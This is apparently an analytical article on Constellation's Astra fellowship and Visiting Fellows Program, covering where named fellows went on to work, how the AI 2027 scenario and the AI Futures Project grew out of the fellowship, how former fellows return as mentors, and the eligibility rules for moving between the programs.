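| Aryan Bhatt | Research with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research | Runs a team at Redwood |
| Michael Chen | Work with METR | METR's policy team |
| Martin Soto | Research with a mentor, subject not given | UK AI Security Institute |
| Felix Binder | Introspection in language models | Scale AI, then Meta |
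| Henry Sleight | Model collapse, introspection and jailbreaks, under Ethan Perez | Constellation's staff |

All seven succeeded, but this is weak evidence for the 80% figure because all but Sleight gave Constellation a testimonial for its website. Their accounts are more useful for showing how Astra led to jobs.

Chen and Bhatt took jobs at the organizations they had worked with as fellows. Chen joined METR's policy team straight after the fellowship and told Constellation that Astra "directly led to my current role". Bhatt learned a lot about doing good research from Shlegeris, which "eventually" led to the job at Redwood. When the fellowship works as a job trial, Astra's placement rate depends partly on how many people its mentors' organizations can afford to hire.

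In a more modest testimonial, Soto praises the endless conversations at Constellation, on subjects from theoretical alignment to governance, but does not credit Astra for the job in the British government.

Binder took longer to reach Meta. Binder's career profile on The Org lists a research post at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and a move to Meta in August 2025. In Astra, Binder studied introspection, meaning a language model's ability to report on its own workings.

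Sleight also studied introspection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and model collapse, the decline that can follow when models learn from other models' output. According to Sleight's personal website, *Hi, I'm Henry!*, the work at Constellation includes managing the Anthropic Fellows Program and supervising more than 15 projects at a time. Constellation now lists Sleight under special projects. Before taking the Constellation job, Sleight led a 30-person program for MATS in London. If that was also before Astra, Sleight was already working in AI safety, and counting the Constellation job as a transition into the field would give Astra too much credit.

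### How AI 2027 began

Astra's best-known product is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that grew out of Lifland and Dean's work with Kokotajlo. The finished version came out on 3 April 2025, a year after the fellowship was due to end. Lifland and Dean were two of its five authors.

Some of the scenario's content may also date from the fellowship. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, meaning the date Kokotajlo thought was as likely to be too early as too late. If Lifland meant the drafts from Astra, the timeline dates from early 2024.

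Kokotajlo might have written something similar without Astra. In August 2021 he had published a shorter scenario, which included large training runs and export controls on AI chips. His co-author Scott Alexander calls the new scenario a "promised sequel" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Astra's contribution was probably to find him two of his co-authors, who might otherwise never have worked with him.

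Alexander also writes that Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, whereas Lifland and Dean say they co-founded it. Alexander lists both of them in the original team, so the disagreement is mostly about who counts as a founder. Either way, Astra helped bring together a new organization as well as a document.

That organization now supplies Astra with mentors. Constellation's mentor list for the third cohort includes Lifland, Dean and Bhatt, along with Shlegeris, Bhatt's own former mentor. The second cohort's list, which Opportunities for Youth reproduced, included Lifland and Chen. Constellation has therefore announced four of the seven known fellows as returning mentors.

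Staff have moved along the same path. Lauren Mangla was listed as a mentor from Constellation for the second cohort and is listed as one from the AI Futures Project for the third. Mentors who have been through the program help new fellows because they know what can be done in a few months, but they also keep the network rather closed. A fellow may learn from a former fellow, take a job with that person's organization and later choose fellows of their own, without Astra drawing much on people outside its circle.

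### What visitors gained

Constellation does not appear to have published a placement rate for the visiting program. When it invited applications in 2025, it wrote only that "dozens" of past participants across all its programs had gone on to jobs focused on safety.

A rate like Astra's would show very little about the Visiting Fellows Program. Visitors must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it, so nearly all of them would have such jobs afterwards even if the visit had been useless. Better evidence would be how many changed their research plans, found collaborators or moved to another employer, and whether they thought they would have done so without coming to Berkeley.

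Alex Mallen told Constellation in a testimonial that, without the program, the job at Redwood and a lasting move to the area would probably not have happened, or would have taken more than a year. This is better evidence than most praise because it compares what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise, and it allows that the program may only have brought the move forward. But Mallen was on EleutherAI's interpretability team during the visit and would count as working in AI safety both before and after it, so the move would not register as a change by the measure Constellation uses for Astra.

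Mallen's job change may also be unusual. Of the five 2024 visitors Constellation profiled, only Mallen is described as having worked for a different employer during the visit.

Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind reports a gain that would be even harder to count. Jenner told Constellation that the visit was "tremendously helpful" for refining views on AI safety and for becoming a better researcher, but did not say that it led to the DeepMind job. This is close to the intellectual progress and stronger network that Constellation promises visitors. Constellation chose both visitors' testimonials, as it did the Astra fellows'.

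### Did anyone do both?

No one is known to have taken part in both programs. None of the eleven Astra fellows known by name (seven from the first cohort and four from the second) is among the six named visitors, and no available biography mentions both programs. For example, The Org's career profile of Binder lists Astra but no visiting fellowship.

This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the six known visitors are a tiny fraction of the total (more than 100 people visited in 2024 alone) and a short biography may leave out a three-month stay. Several Astra fellows could have come back as visitors without any public record of it.

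The closest evidence of anyone moving between the programs is in the acknowledgments of a 2024 research paper. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses an understanding of a small model's internal workings to prove a minimum level of accuracy for it. Its eight authors thank Constellation and FAR Labs for hosting "a subset of the authors", including through Visiting Fellows and Astra. This could mean that one author took part in both programs, or that some were Visiting Fellows and others were Astra fellows. The second is more likely, since both programs began on the same day in January 2024 and the paper came out that June. MATS's short biographies of the first two authors, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, mention neither program.

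In the same acknowledgments, Gross and colleagues thank both Jenner, a visitor, and Bhatt, an Astra fellow, for discussions and feedback. People from the two programs could evidently help with the same research without switching programs.

For most of the period, people could move only from Astra to the Visiting Fellows Program. After April 2024, Astra fellows could apply to become visitors, but visitors who wanted to join Astra had to wait for the January 2026 cohort.

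Constellation discouraged some of this movement but did not forbid it. Its 2025 call for visitors was for people who had not spent much time in its office, where former Astra fellows had spent about three months. The current terms do not include that condition, so former fellows who now work full-time on AI safety, as over 80% of the first cohort supposedly do, appear to be eligible.

Constellation also limits visiting fellows to six months in any two-year period. Someone who used all six months from September 2026 could not return until September 2028, but someone who stayed for three could come back for another three before then. Constellation does not say whether time in Astra counts toward the limit. If it does, the third cohort's fellows will have only about one month left when they finish in February 2027, which is too short for a normal visit. Otherwise, they could stay on as visitors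 for another six months if they had the money and full-time work in the field.

Many former Astra fellows would have no reason to apply to the Visiting Fellows Program, because they can keep in touch with people at Constellation without it. Constellation gives established people and organizations in its network continuing access to the office and hosts short visits outside the program.

In the other direction, Astra has no rule against admitting former visitors. For the independent route, its strategy and governance stream seeks people with several years of full-time safety work, which many visitors would have. But a visitor with a secure job in the field has less need for a program meant to lead to one, and would have to leave that job for about five months.

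Some people join Astra after taking part in other programs. One member of the second cohort, who worked with Redwood on AI control, had previously been a MATS scholar and before that a software engineer on Google's Gemini models. Constellation also named MATS alumni among the junior applicants it wanted for the strategy stream. A mentored project at MATS is the kind of experience that helps an Astra application. Visiting Constellation is a less obvious way to prepare for Astra, because visitors already work in the field.

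In April 2026, while recruiting for Astra's strategy stream, Constellation suggested that people with full-time AI safety experience and a strong pitch could also apply to Visiting Fellows or to its incubator, which gives new organizations four months of funding and support. The suggestion was for applicants, who had not yet taken part in either program. Someone who applied to Astra and became a Visiting Fellow instead would have taken part in only one of the two.
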